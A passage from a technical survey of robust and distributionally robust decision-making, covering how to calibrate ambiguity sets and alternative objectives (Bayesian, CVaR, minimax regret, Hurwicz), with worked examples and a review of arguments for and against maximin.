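Suppose acting has led to the trap once in 100 trials, so the nominal risk is 0.01. If the adversary picks a risk of 0.05, the best way to guess which model produced a record of 100 trials is to choose the adversary's model if there are three or more failures and the nominal model otherwise. This guess is wrong for 8 per cent of records from the nominal model and 12 per cent of records from the adversary's, an average of 10 per cent. A threshold of 10 per cent therefore sets the limit m at about 0.05, and a threshold of 20 per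 cent sets it at about 0.035. In both cases the planner acts slowly. With 20 failures in 2,000 trials, the 10 per cent threshold gives a limit of about 0.017 and the planner acts.

Because the test uses the whole record, it can also show that rectangular sets are too cautious. In the ten-stage task, each stage has an estimated success rate of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.02. The detection-error probability is about 13 per cent if the adversary lowers one stage to 0.85, but about 0.02 per cent if it lowers all ten, so the planner would almost certainly have noticed the larger change.

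The planner has to choose the threshold, and 10 per cent is a convention, like 95 per cent confidence. The rule also covers only errors that past data could have revealed. If the environment changes, the planner may face a new model that is very easy to tell from the old one.

### Working back from an acceptable return

Target-based rules begin with the return that the planner needs. In the info-gap method, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, the planner proceeds in this way:

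1. State the lowest acceptable return.
2. For each policy, find the largest radius at which its worst-case return still reaches that level.
3. Choose the policy with the largest such radius.

Gotoh and colleagues describe essentially the same rule and call it satisficing. The table applies the rule to the three-action example and gives the highest risk at which each action still meets the target.

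| Required return | Act | Act slowly | Idle | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.126 | any risk | idle |
| 12 | 0.035 | 0.070 | never meets it | act slowly |
| 15 | 0.018 | 0.014 | never meets it | act |

Setting a target return gives the same policies as maximin at suitable radii. For example, a planner who requires 12 acts slowly, as does a maximin planner with m = 0.070. A hospital or factory may know what return it needs without knowing which radius is right, so a target can be easier to choose. But the policy can be very sensitive to that target. Raising the required return from exactly 10 to 10.1 changes the policy from idling to acting slowly.

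Robust satisficing, in its more recent form, also limits how badly the policy does once it misses the target. The planner looks for the smallest k for which the return under every model is at least

target − k × (distance from the nominal model).

If the target is 12, the nominal risk is 0 and e measures the distance, k is 51 for acting and 19 for acting slowly. Acting therefore falls short of the target by at most 0.51 for each percentage point of risk, and acting slowly by at most 0.19. Idling is not allowed because it misses the target even under the nominal model.

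Neither version measures how likely the true model is to fall within the tolerated range. A tolerance of 0.070 is generous if the risk is probably about 0.01 and useless if it is probably about 0.1. Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, object that fixing either a confidence level or a worst-case target ignores how much performance the policy loses in all other cases.

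### Signs of a brittle or over-cautious policy

Whichever rule the planner uses, some further checks can show that the radius is wrong.

A policy may be brittle if its actions change at a very small radius. With a nominal risk of 0.018, the three-action planner acts, but it switches to acting slowly once the set includes a risk of 0.020. The switch alone is weak evidence of brittleness, because the two actions are almost equally good at that point. The planner should also check how quickly the original policy gets worse as the risk rises further. At a risk of 0.08, acting earns 7.9 and acting slowly earns 11.6, so the early switch is a real warning in this case.

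Over-caution often shows up in the adversary's model, which the planner can inspect. In that model, a machine may go from perfect condition to total failure in one step, or all unrelated components may get worse at once. In *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections*, Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in investment, where an adversary that can choose anew at every instant can keep depressing an asset's expected return throughout the period. They let the adversary disturb the investor's prior over expected returns only once, and report less pessimistic portfolios at matched radii.

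Another sign is a safety bound that fails much less often than the planner allowed. In Petrik and Russel's full decision problems, for example, the violation rate was zero at 95 per cent confidence. Checking this takes a fair number of test models. If the bound failed 5 per cent of the time, the planner would need 59 independent test models to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

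The planner should also compare the policy with doing nothing, and with the policy for a set that contains every possible model. If the policy is identical to the one for that set, the data have had no effect on it. The planner then needs more data, more structural knowledge or a smaller radius, and the tests can show whether a smaller radius would have done better.

A maximin policy can earn less than another policy that has the same guarantee. The coin-tossing policy, for example, guaranteed as much as learning but earned less under almost every model. Grand-Clément shows that when the set is a finite list of models, at least one maximin policy is Pareto optimal, but a solver may return a different one. To avoid this, the planner can take the policies that share the best guarantee and compare how they perform under the other models in the set.

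### Replacing bus engines

Blesch and Eisenhauer apply robust planning to a well-known problem in economics, deciding when to replace the engines of city buses. Each month the manager either maintains a bus, at a cost that rises with its mileage, or replaces the engine at a fixed cost, which resets the mileage to zero. The data are 4,292 monthly readings from 37 buses. Mileage rises each month by zero, one or two steps of 5,000 miles, and the manager is uncertain about the probabilities of these three increases.

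They build KL sets with radius

(χ² quantile at the chosen confidence level)/(2N),

where the χ² distribution has two degrees of freedom and N is 55, the average number of observations per mileage level. The robust planner expects buses to run up more miles and therefore keeps old engines longer. At 75,000 miles, it chooses maintenance over replacement 43 per cent of the time at 95 per cent confidence, compared with 25 per cent for the nominal planner. Anyone who expected a cautious manager to replace engines early would be wrong here, because the cost of maintenance depends on the mileage at the start of the month and a new engine would soon wear as well.

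If the true model is the worst one in the 95 per cent set, the nominal policy does about 14 per cent worse than its planner expected. But it still does better than the policy for the 95 per cent set unless the true model is at least about as bad as the worst one in a 50 per cent set. A 50 per cent set contains the true probabilities about half the time, and some of the errors outside it are harmless, so the nominal policy should do better more often than not.

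They find the best confidence level by simulation. From each distribution in a grid of possible mileage distributions, they draw 100 samples of 55 observations. For each sample, they compute policies at confidence levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, then run those policies under the distribution that produced the sample. The best level depends on how they combine the results.

| Criterion | Best confidence level | KL radius |
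|---|---|---|
| Highest performance under the least favourable distribution | 0.36 | 0.008 |
| Lowest maximum regret | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Highest average over all distributions | 0 | 0 |

A 95 per cent set has a radius of 0.054, nearly seven times the largest value in the table. Even a planner who cares only about the least favourable distribution should therefore use a much smaller set than the conventional 95 per cent one. A smaller set is enough because, when the true distribution is bad, the sample usually reflects this, so the nominal model is already pessimistic.

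These results come from simulations, so they don't show how either policy would have done on later bus data. The grid also gives as much weight to distributions that no bus fleet would produce as to realistic ones. One such distribution has an 80 per cent chance of more than 10,000 miles in a month, when the actual figure was 1.2 per cent. Blesch and Eisenhauer also raised the maintenance and replacement costs above the original estimates, because at those estimates uncertainty about mileage had little effect on the decisions. With the original costs, the choice of radius would hardly have mattered.

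In *A data-driven robust approach to a problem of optimal replacement in maintenance*, Shahri Majarshin, Marandi and colleagues study a machine with one critical component, such as a wind turbine's gearbox, over the machine's whole life. They use KL and likelihood-based ambiguity sets and give a statistical upper bound on the robust policy's cost. They report that robust policies had more stable results than traditional methods in their computational experiments.

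### Investing with a learned radius

A fixed radius may be too large when markets are calm and too small when they are turbulent. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) trains a neural network to choose the radius of a Wasserstein set each day from recent market data. The training pulls the radius towards the 90th percentile of the forecast error, penalises large radii and rewards good investment results. A second network sets the centre of the set by forecasting the next day's returns.

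The table gives results for 20 American stocks over 515 trading days that Guo kept out of the training.

| Method | Annual return | Worst month | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without robustness | −25.2% | −17.4% | none |
| Equal amounts in every stock | 6.9% | −7.3% | none |
| Set around past returns | 4.6% | −6.0% | 7.9 |
| Set around the forecast, fixed radius | 27.5% | −7.1% | 35.4 |
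| Set around the forecast, learned radius | 26.3% | −7.0% | 24.3 |

Both robust methods that used the forecast did far better than the same forecast without robustness. The method that centred the set on past returns earned less than buying equal amounts of every stock, so the centre of the set mattered more than how the radius was chosen. Learning the radius did not increase returns compared with a fixed radius tuned on validation data. The smaller average radius is hard to interpret because, with radii this large, the formula Guo gives would put almost equal amounts in every stock. That is inconsistent with the returns, so the experiment must have rescaled the radius in some way.

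The learned sets contained the actual outcome 76 per cent of the time, below the 90 per cent target, because training sacrificed some coverage to improve performance. When Guo removed the term that ties the radius to the forecast error, the radius shrank to 1, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost 10.6 per cent a year. Training a network only on investment results can therefore make the set too small to protect the portfolio. These results come from one market over about two years.

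### Finding a route after traffic has changed

Poursoltani, Delage and Georghiou (2023), in *Robust Data-driven Prescriptiveness Optimization*, tuned radii by validation and tested them after the environment had changed. A driver chooses a route through a network of 45 points and 97 roads, using 200 pieces of side information that help predict travel times. After training, the average travel time on each road rises by a random amount, up to a maximum that varies from 0 to 60 per cent across the tests. This is a single decision rather than a Markov decision process, but the problem of choosing a radius is the same.

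They tuned the size of each ambiguity set on 400 validation cases and measured the result on 1,000 others. The validation cases had undergone a change of the same maximum size as the test cases, a match that most planners could not expect. Each policy was scored by how much it closed the gap between one fixed route that ignores the side information and a driver who knows every travel time in advance. A negative score means the policy did worse than the fixed route.

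With no change in traffic, the nominal and robust policies did about equally well. When travel times rose by up to 50 per cent, the nominal policy and the policies that minimised worst-case travel time and worst-case regret all failed to beat the fixed route in about three quarters of the 50 repetitions. At 60 per cent, their typical scores were no longer positive. Tuning the radius did not help, even when the validation data had changed as much as the test data. A fourth policy used the same kind of ambiguity set but maximised the worst-case share of the gap closed, so its objective measured performance against the fixed route. It beat the fixed route in at least three quarters of the repetitions at 50 per cent, and closed a median of 4 per cent of the gap at 60 per cent.

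## Replacing the worst case with another objective

In the route-finding tests, changing the objective helped where tuning the radius had failed. A planner can also change the objective in a Markov decision process by judging policies on something other than their worst case. Each alternative has its own settings, and it is an improvement only if the planner can justify those settings more easily than a radius.

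The act-or-idle problem clearly shows how the alternative objectives differ when the planner knows nothing about the risk e and must choose once between acting forever and idling forever. With γ = 0.95, acting is worth 20/(1 + 19e), which is 20 if e = 0 and 1 if e = 1. Idling is worth 10. Under maximin, the planner idles because acting is worth only 1 in the worst case.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) keeps maximin but adds a tie-breaking rule. Among the policies with the highest guarantee, the planner accepts only one that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under some. The paper's example is a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't respond to the drone's policy, so planning only for the worst wind may be too cautious. The rule would reject the earlier coin-tossing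 policy when the model is fixed, but it wouldn't change the act-or-idle planner's choice, because only idling guarantees 10.

### The average over plausible models

A Bayesian planner gives every model a probability and solves

max over π of the average of R(π,P) over the posterior μ.

This objective has no radius to choose, but the decision depends on the prior. The table gives the average value of acting under each of four priors on e. The log-uniform prior gives every factor of ten the same probability.

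| Belief about e | Average value of acting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 3.2 | idle |
| Log-uniform from 0.01 to 1 | 7.7 | idle |
| Log-uniform from 0.0001 to 1 | 13.5 | act |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 10.5 | act |

Uniform and log-uniform priors are both common ways to express ignorance, but they lead to opposite decisions. With the log-uniform prior, the decision also depends on the lower end of the range, which a planner can hardly know without data.

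Data soon matter more than the prior. Starting from the uniform prior, acting becomes the better choice on average after 11 trials without a failure, whereas the exact binomial bound requires 82. After those 11 trials, the Bayesian planner still assigns a 52 per cent probability to a risk above the threshold of 0.053, but it acts because the possible gain from a low risk outweighs the possible loss from a high one.

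The average return over several models differs from the return under the average model. If e is equally likely to be 0 or 1, acting is worth 10.5 on average, but under the average risk of 0.5 it is worth 1.9. Planning with the average model is as easy as ordinary planning, but here it reverses the decision. Grand-Clément notes that maximising the average return is intractable in general, even with two models. The best policy may also have to depend on past transitions, because they carry information about which model is true.

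Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a correct prior removes the optimizer's curse, making the chosen policy's true return equal its estimated return on average. They checked this on a problem with five states and three actions, using 100 observations and true models drawn from the planner's prior. When they planned with observed frequencies, the estimated return was consistently much higher than the true return. Planning with the average posterior model reduced the gap slightly, and maximising the average return removed it.

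*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows when averaging does better than caution. In its simplest example, a player chooses between two slot machines for 100 rounds. The records cover only one machine, which pays half the time. The models in an ensemble trained on these records disagree roughly ten times as much over the unseen machine as over the familiar one. A planner that penalizes disagreement heavily enough therefore never tries the unseen machine.

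The Bayesian player tries the unfamiliar machine, then settles on whichever machine seems better. It did slightly worse than the cautious player when the unfamiliar machine was worse, and much better when that machine was better. Ten trial rounds lose at most 5 of the 50 wins the player expects from the familiar machine, whereas a machine that always pays out would add 50. The act-or-idle planner can't experiment with so little risk, because its trap is irreversible.

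Ni and colleagues then built an algorithm for larger problems, NEUBAY, and tested it on 33 datasets. It performed about as well as the leading cautious methods overall and beat the previous best results on seven datasets. On the more realistic tasks, it did best when the data came from poor policies, or from mediocre ones that had covered a moderate range of situations.

Without a penalty, estimates of future value tend to drift upwards. NEUBAY counters this with long simulated runs, usually of 64 to 512 steps, which reduce the weight of the estimated value at the end of the run. At γ = 0.99, that weight is 95 per cent after 5 steps but only 8 per cent after 256. The algorithm ends a run early if the models in the ensemble disagree by more than a threshold. NEUBAY still requires some calibration, because the planner has to choose this threshold and the ensemble is only a rough substitute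 for a posterior.

### The average over the worst models

A planner who wants protection against bad models, but not only against the single worst one, can average over the worst part of the posterior. This average is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a tail fraction t, it is the mean of the expected returns in the worst fraction t of the models. Lobo and colleagues combine it with the overall mean in what they call the soft-robust objective:

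max over π of (1 − λ) × (mean of R(π,P)) + λ × (CVaR of R(π,P)).

The weight λ ranges from 0 (the Bayesian objective) to 1 (pure CVaR). Unlike the percentile criterion, CVaR depends on how bad the worst models are.

In the earlier example, where e is 0.01 with probability 0.9 and 0.5 with probability 0.1, the percentile planner acted. Under CVaR with a 10 per cent tail, only e = 0.5 counts, so acting is worth 1.9 and the planner idles. It would act under pure CVaR only if the tail covered more than 22 per cent of the probability. If the objective combines CVaR at a 10 per cent tail with the mean, which is 15.3, the planner acts as long as λ, the weight on CVaR, is below 0.40.

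The objective is still a worst case, but over beliefs. Lobo and colleagues prove that it equals the lowest average return an adversary can reach by reweighting the posterior. The adversary may multiply each model's probability by any factor between

1 − λ and 1 − λ + λ/t,

as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. With λ = 0.5 and t = 0.1, the factors run from 0.5 to 5.5, so the adversary can raise the probability of the high risk from 10 to 55 per cent. A planner who finds 55 per cent implausible should choose a smaller λ or a larger t.

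Computing the best policy is NP-hard. Lobo and colleagues give a mixed-integer program that finds the best stationary deterministic policy in small problems, and an approximation based on a robust Markov decision process for larger ones. In two small but realistic problem domains, they report policies much less conservative than those from existing approximations to the percentile criterion. They assume that the model is unknown but fixed, which suits cases such as chemotherapy, where a patient's current state gives some information about how that patient responds to treatment.

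The planner no longer needs a radius, but it still needs a prior and must choose t and λ. Lobo and colleagues describe both parameters as specific to each application, so the data don't determine them. The tail fraction at least has a plain meaning, as does the level of the percentile criterion.

### The largest regret

Minimax regret requires a set of models but no probabilities. The planner solves

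min over π of max over P in 𝒫 of [ max over π′ of R(π′,P) − R(π,P) ].

For each model, the comparison is with the best policy for that model, instead of with one fixed baseline.

If e can be anything from 0 to 1, idling has its largest regret at e = 0, where idling is worth 10 and acting is worth 20. Acting has its largest regret at e = 1, where acting is worth 1 and idling is worth 10. The largest regret is 10 for idling and 9 for acting, so the planner acts. If entering the trap also carries a penalty C, acting at e = 1 is worth 1 − 0.95C. Its regret then exceeds 10 once C is more than about 1.05, slightly more than the reward for one step of acting, and the planner idles instead.

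Without this extra cost, the upper end of the set does not affect the decision, because the regret from acting stays below 10 however high the risk is. The lower end does matter, because if the planner rules out risks below 0.003, the largest regret from idling falls to 8.9 and it idles. Ruling out a risk of 0.003 at 95 per cent confidence would take about 1,000 safe trials, so few records could show whether the true risk is 0.003 or zero.

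Regret also depends on options that the planner would never choose. Suppose a third option pays 0.6e per step, so it is worth 12 at e = 1 and nothing at e = 0. Its largest regret is 20, so the planner rejects it. But adding it raises the largest regret from acting to 11, while the largest regret from idling stays at 10, so the planner switches from acting to idling.

The planner can reduce its regret by not committing fully to either action. If it acts forever with probability 10/19 and otherwise idles forever, its largest expected regret is only 4.7. Idling for 12 steps and then acting forever has a largest regret of 4.9, even though the planner learns nothing while it waits. A manager might find either policy hard to defend.

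Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, compute regret step by step for problems where the planner minimises the cost of reaching a goal. They charge each action with the loss it causes if the planner behaves optimally afterwards:

regret(s) = loss(s,a) + expected regret of the next state.

This equation is exact for a single known model. To plan over a set of models, the method lets an adversary choose one at every step to maximise the total regret. The paper states that this gives the exact minimax regret if the uncertainty is independent across states and actions, and that a stationary deterministic policy is then enough.

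The act-or-idle problem meets this condition but contradicts the claim. The step-by-step adversary can choose e = 0 while the planner idles and e = 1 once the planner acts. Idling for 12 steps and then acting is therefore assigned a regret of about 9.5, although its regret is at most 4.9 under any single model. The method would instead act immediately, with a regret of 9. The error arises because an action's loss depends on the best possible return, which depends on the whole model.

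When the errors are linked, Rigter and colleagues let the adversary change the model only every n steps. Replacing n with a larger multiple of n never worsens the bound on regret, but the computation for each state can grow exponentially with n.

They tested the method on three kinds of problem, each with 12 or 15 possible models. In one, a doctor chooses treatments for a patient over a week. In another, a rescuer crosses a grid where the positions of swamps and obstacles are uncertain. In the third, an underwater glider crosses part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time of day, with currents taken from real forecasts.

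Rigter and colleagues' method generally had lower maximum regret than maximin, planning with the average model, or an earlier approximation of regret. An exact search over stationary deterministic policies also did well, but it was too slow for the treatment problems. With larger n, the new method did better than this search because the new method's policies could change over time. Rigter and colleagues report that these policies also did well on 100 new models per problem, though less clearly in the glider tests. All these scores measure regret, so they don't show how much average return the policies gave up.

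With minimax regret, the calibration problem becomes how to choose the set of comparison models and the list of alternatives. The planner has to justify the most favourable model in the set as carefully as the least favourable.

### A mix of the best and worst cases

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism. For a policy, it takes the form

α × (lowest R(π,P) in 𝒫) + (1 − α) × (highest R(π,P) in 𝒫),

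where α is a pessimism index between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the planner follows maximin.

*Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) illustrates the appeal of replacing the worst-case objective. One option has a utility between 4.8 and 6, and another between 4.7 and 950. Maximin picks the first because its worst case is better by 0.1. The Hurwicz criterion, which gives weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best, picks the second for every α below about 0.9999.

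In the act-or-idle problem, acting scores 20 − 19α when e can be anything from 0 to 1, so the planner acts if α is below 0.53. According to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), Strat interpreted α as the decision maker's subjective probability that the ambiguity will turn out unfavourably. On this reading, the planner is a Bayesian who believes that e is either 0 or 1.

The threshold for α changes if the planner applies the criterion at every step. The value of acting then satisfies

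v = 1 + 0.95 × [ α × 0 + (1 − α) × v ],

which is the ordinary equation with a risk of α. The planner now acts only if α is below 0.053, a tenth of the previous limit. An index that seems moderate for a single decision can therefore be extremely pessimistic when the planner applies it repeatedly.

Most results on computational complexity come from simpler problems, such as choosing a route when the travel costs follow one of K known scenarios. *Combinatorial optimization problems with uncertain costs and the OWA criterion* (2013) shows that finding the best route under the Hurwicz criterion is NP-hard when there are three or more scenarios and the worst case has any weight. *Approximating multiobjective combinatorial optimization problems with the OWA criterion* (2018) reduces the task to K worst-case problems, so a good method for worst-case planning also helps here. Neither result covers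 policies that respond to chance events.

A planner who uses the Hurwicz criterion still has to choose a radius, which determines the models in the set, and must now justify α as well. If the set contains risks up to 0.06 instead of 1, the act-or-idle planner acts for every α below 0.94.

### The worst distribution of models

A planner who knows something about how likely each model is, but doesn't trust a single prior, can choose a family of priors and maximise the average return under the worst of them, as Xu and Mannor do.

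Suppose the act-or-idle planner knows only that e is at most 0.01 with probability at least 0.95. In the worst distribution, e is 0.01 with probability 0.95 and 1 with probability 0.05. If nature draws e once, acting is worth 0.95 × 16.8 + 0.05 × 1, or about 16.0, and the planner acts.

The version that a planner can compute efficiently instead assumes a fresh draw at every step. Grand-Clément proves that only the average transition probabilities matter in this version. If the distributions for different states are independent and the set of possible averages is closed and convex, the problem becomes an ordinary robust Markov decision process over those averages. Here the highest average risk is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595. At that risk, acting is worth 9.4, so the planner idles.

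The same beliefs therefore lead to opposite decisions. With a single draw, the planner acts if the probability that the risk is at most 0.01 exceeds 57 per cent, whereas with a fresh draw at every step that probability must exceed 95.7 per cent. If the risk is a fixed property of the machine, using fresh draws makes the calculation easier but the planner much too cautious.

*Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (Yu and Xu, 2015) extends Xu and Mannor's nested-set method to allow separate sets, maximum as well as minimum probabilities, and limits on means and variances. Separate sets help when the plausible models form several clusters, as when machines come from two factories. The problem remains tractable if the states are independent, the sets are convex, and any two sets are either separate or nested. Yu and Xu report better results than nominal planning, maximin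 and Xu and Mannor's original method in simulated machine-replacement and path-planning problems.

A limit on the mean can be especially useful. The ten sites in the earlier example had an average risk of 0.017. If the planner is confident that the average risk is no higher than 0.03, acting is worth at least 12.7, however much the risk varies between sites. This holds for both single and repeated draws because the value of acting is convex in e, so spreading the risk around its mean can only raise the average value.

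This approach replaces the radius with statements about probability. A planner with data from many similar systems can estimate a mean or a frequency directly. Without such data, a claim like "at least 95 per cent" is as hard to justify as a radius.

### Robustness as risk aversion

A risk-averse planner trusts its model but dislikes outcomes that vary. Its objective can be mathematically identical to a robust one. Grand-Clément sets out the correspondence for several risk measures, writing P for the original distribution over outcomes.

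| Measure of risk | What an equivalent adversary may do |
|---|---|
| CVaR with tail fraction t | Multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/t |
| Exponential utility with risk aversion θ | Choose any distribution, but pay a penalty of KL/θ |
| Entropic value at risk at level t | Choose any distribution within a KL radius of log(1/t) |

If the adversary can multiply each outcome's probability by at most 1/t, it makes the average as low as possible by multiplying the probabilities of the worst outcomes by 1/t until they add up to 1. Those outcomes are the worst fraction t, so the resulting average is the CVaR at level t.

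Exponential utility values a random return X at

−(1/θ) log( average of exp(−θX) ).

Exponential utility with risk-aversion parameter θ gives low returns extra weight, as the KL adversary does. A planner can replace a fixed KL radius δ with a suitable KL penalty and get the same policy. Entropic value at risk is the highest value, over all θ, of the utility's certainty equivalent minus δ/θ.

Averaging over the worst fraction t of outcomes multiplies each probability by at most 1/t, which keeps the KL divergence within log(1/t). A KL set of radius δ is therefore at least as cautious as averaging over the worst fraction e^(−δ) of outcomes. This fraction is about half for a radius of 0.7 and 5 per cent for a radius of 3.

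The planner can also translate a radius into a choice between a sure amount and a gamble. In the three-state example with values 0, 8 and 10, the KL radius of 0.005 gave a best λ of about 8.4, which corresponds to a risk aversion of 1/8.4, or about 0.12. Someone with that risk aversion would rather have a certain 3.6 than a coin toss between 0 and 10. A planner who finds this too cautious has a reason to choose a smaller radius.

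But the translation differs from state to state. For a small radius, the matching risk aversion is about

θ ≈ √(2δ) / (standard deviation of the next state's value).

If the values in another state vary ten times as much, the same radius implies a tenth of the risk aversion. A planner who wants the same risk aversion in every state should therefore fix the penalty and let the radius vary.

A tail level also has a different effect when the planner applies it at each step instead of to the whole run. Suppose the risk of acting is known to be 0.01 and the planner uses CVaR with a 20 per cent tail. Applying CVaR at each step multiplies the risk by five and gives acting a value of 10.3, so the planner acts. Applying it to the total return averages the worst 20 per cent of runs and gives acting a value of 8.1, so the planner idles.

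The step-by-step version is an ordinary robust Markov decision process with an (s,a)-rectangular set. The version for whole runs corresponds to an adversary whose limits link all the steps, and it is generally hard to solve. Grand-Clément notes that the value of the step-by-step version can depend on when rewards arrive, even if the distribution of the total return stays the same. Under fairly general conditions, exponential utility is the only measure that avoids this, along with its two extremes, the plain average and the worst case.

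The reasons for caution differ despite the mathematical equivalence. If a company runs 1,000 machines, each with a known, independent risk of 0.01, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so the company has little reason to be risk-averse about any one machine. But an error in the estimated risk affects every machine at once.

*Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (2019) separates these two kinds of uncertainty by putting a prior on the unknown parameter and applying risk aversion to that parameter. It supports this approach with the Ellsberg experiment, in which many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds.

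Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control*, take a similar approach for systems that change continuously. As in their investment problem, the adversary changes the prior only once, here within a KL radius of δ, and does not change how each model behaves. For a fixed policy, the earlier KL formula gives the worst average return if the values of next states are replaced with the returns under whole models. They add that the radius is hard to calibrate when the adversary's power renews at every moment, because small changes in the radius then have large effects on performance.

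The prior is changed only once, so the problem can't be solved by working backwards state by state. The method alternates between estimating the worst average by simulation and improving the policy. The reported results are less pessimistic on a synthetic control problem and on portfolio selection with real data.

Suppose the act-or-idle planner again gives a probability of 0.9 to e = 0.01 and 0.1 to e = 0.5. It stops acting once δ exceeds about 0.42. At that radius, the adversary can raise the probability of the higher risk from 10 to 46 per cent. Judging whether a belief of 46 per cent is reasonable may be easier than judging a limit on every transition. But no KL radius protects the planner against a risk of 1, because the prior gives that risk zero probability.

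## Whether maximin and the choice of set can be justified

Changing the objective doesn't settle how cautious a planner should be, because the planner must then choose a prior, a tail fraction or a pessimism index instead of a radius for the ambiguity set. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether anyone should judge a choice by its worst case. Some of their arguments concern the worst outcome and others the worst probability model. Only the arguments about probability models apply directly to robust planning.

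### Wald's rule and Ellsberg's urns

The statistician Abraham Wald treated statistical inference as a game against nature. He argued that a statistician who can't predict nature's choice may reasonably prepare for the worst, without claiming that nature is hostile. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he recommended the maximin rule for problems in which no prior distribution exists or the experimenter doesn't know it.

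Wald also showed that, under fairly general conditions, a Bayesian with some prior would make the same choice as a maximin planner. In the act-or-idle problem with risks up to 0.06, this prior puts all its weight on 0.06. The maximin planner therefore acts as if the risk were certain to be 0.06, even though the
 problem assumes only that the risk is unknown within the set.

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) gives reason to think that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In its example, Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, Urn II holds 50 of each, and a winning bet pays $100. Most people had no preference between the colours but preferred to draw from Urn II, whichever colour they bet on.

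No single probability explains these choices. Someone who prefers Urn II for a bet on red and also for a bet on black must think that each colour is less than 50 per cent likely in Urn I, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1. A set of probabilities does explain the choices. If the chance of red in Urn I can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst-case average payoff is $40 for either bet on Urn I and $50 for either bet on Urn II. Judging each bet only by its worst outcome would not explain the choices, because every bet can pay nothing.

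Ellsberg's evidence came from informal questioning, and a minority preferred Urn I. But many people, including Leonard Savage, kept to their choices after learning that those choices violated the standard axioms of rational choice, which Savage himself had proposed. Kuhn and colleagues likewise defend the worst-case criterion by citing findings from psychology and neuroscience that many decision makers have a low tolerance for ambiguity. This evidence shows that the attitude is common and can survive reflection, but not that a hospital or a factory ought to adopt it.

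Ellsberg did not recommend maximin alone, because it ignores probability judgements for which there is evidence. His rule gives weight to both the best estimate and the worst case, as Xu and Mannor's trade-off curve does. He takes the worst case over all the distributions that still seem reasonable to the person choosing, so the set depends on that person's judgement.

### What the axioms prove

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave maximin over a set of probabilities an axiomatic basis. The journal version appeared in 1989. They consider a person who ranks "acts", where an act gives a prize, or a lottery with known odds, in each possible state of the world. A mixture of two acts gives the first act's result with some known probability and the second's otherwise. Their conditions are as follows:

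1. The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons never run in a circle.
2. If one act is at least as good as another in every state, the person ranks it at least as high.
3. If f is better than g and g is better than h, then f mixed with a small enough chance of h is still better than g, and h mixed with a small enough chance of f is still worse than g.
4. Mixing two acts, in the same proportion, with something that is the same in every state does not change their ranking.
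5. If the person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
6. The person is not indifferent between all acts.

The theorem states that the first five conditions hold exactly when there is a utility function and a closed, convex set of probability distributions such that the person ranks each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. The sixth condition makes the set unique.

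Ordinary expected utility strengthens the fourth condition by requiring that mixing with any act leave the ranking unchanged. Urn I shows why somemight reject this. An equal mixture of a bet on red and a bet on black wins half the time, whatever the urn contains. If the set of probabilities for red runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the mixture is worth $50 under maximin and each bet alone is worth $40. The fifth condition allows for such hedging.

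The theorem derives the set from a person's preferences. Suppose one person values a bet on either colour from Urn I as highly as a known 40 per cent chance of winning, and another values it as highly as a known 30 per cent chance. Their sets of probabilities for each colour run from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.3 to 0.7, respectively. They have the same information, and both can satisfy all six conditions. So can an ordinary Bayesian, whose set contains a single distribution. The theorem is therefore compatible with any radius, including zero, and does not determine which set the evidence supports.

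Gilboa and Schmeidler also interpret the set as the possible distributions in a statistical problem, in which case the axioms imply Wald's criterion. This interpretation further assumes that the set representing someone's preferences is the same as the set of distributions that remain possible.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* defines two rules over the same set of distributions. Choosing f over g is "objectively rational" if f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every distribution in the set, and "subjectively rational" if f's lowest expected utility over the set is at least as high as g's. In the act-or-idle problem with risks up to 0.05, acting is better under every model, so anyone who accepts the set can defend acting without maximin. With risks from 0 to 0.06, acting is better under some models and idling under others, and maximin selects idling. Maximin is therefore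 in dispute only for sets that extend to both sides of the risk threshold.

### Letting one remote possibility decide

The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, while the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Under maximin, the New Yorker should therefore stay, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job, and the same reasoning would rule out ever crossing a street.

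Harsanyi's example applies maximin to outcomes, whereas a robust planner applies it to models and averages over outcomes within each model. A planner who was sure that the risk of a crash was below one in a million could therefore take the flight. In the act-or-idle problem, maximin over outcomes would reject acting at any positive risk, but maximin over models accepts acting as long as every risk in the set is below 0.053. Harsanyi objects that maximin over outcomes violates continuity, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's third condition rules out this violation. Under that condition, if the Chicago job is better than the New York job, it must remain better when it carries a small enough known chance of death.

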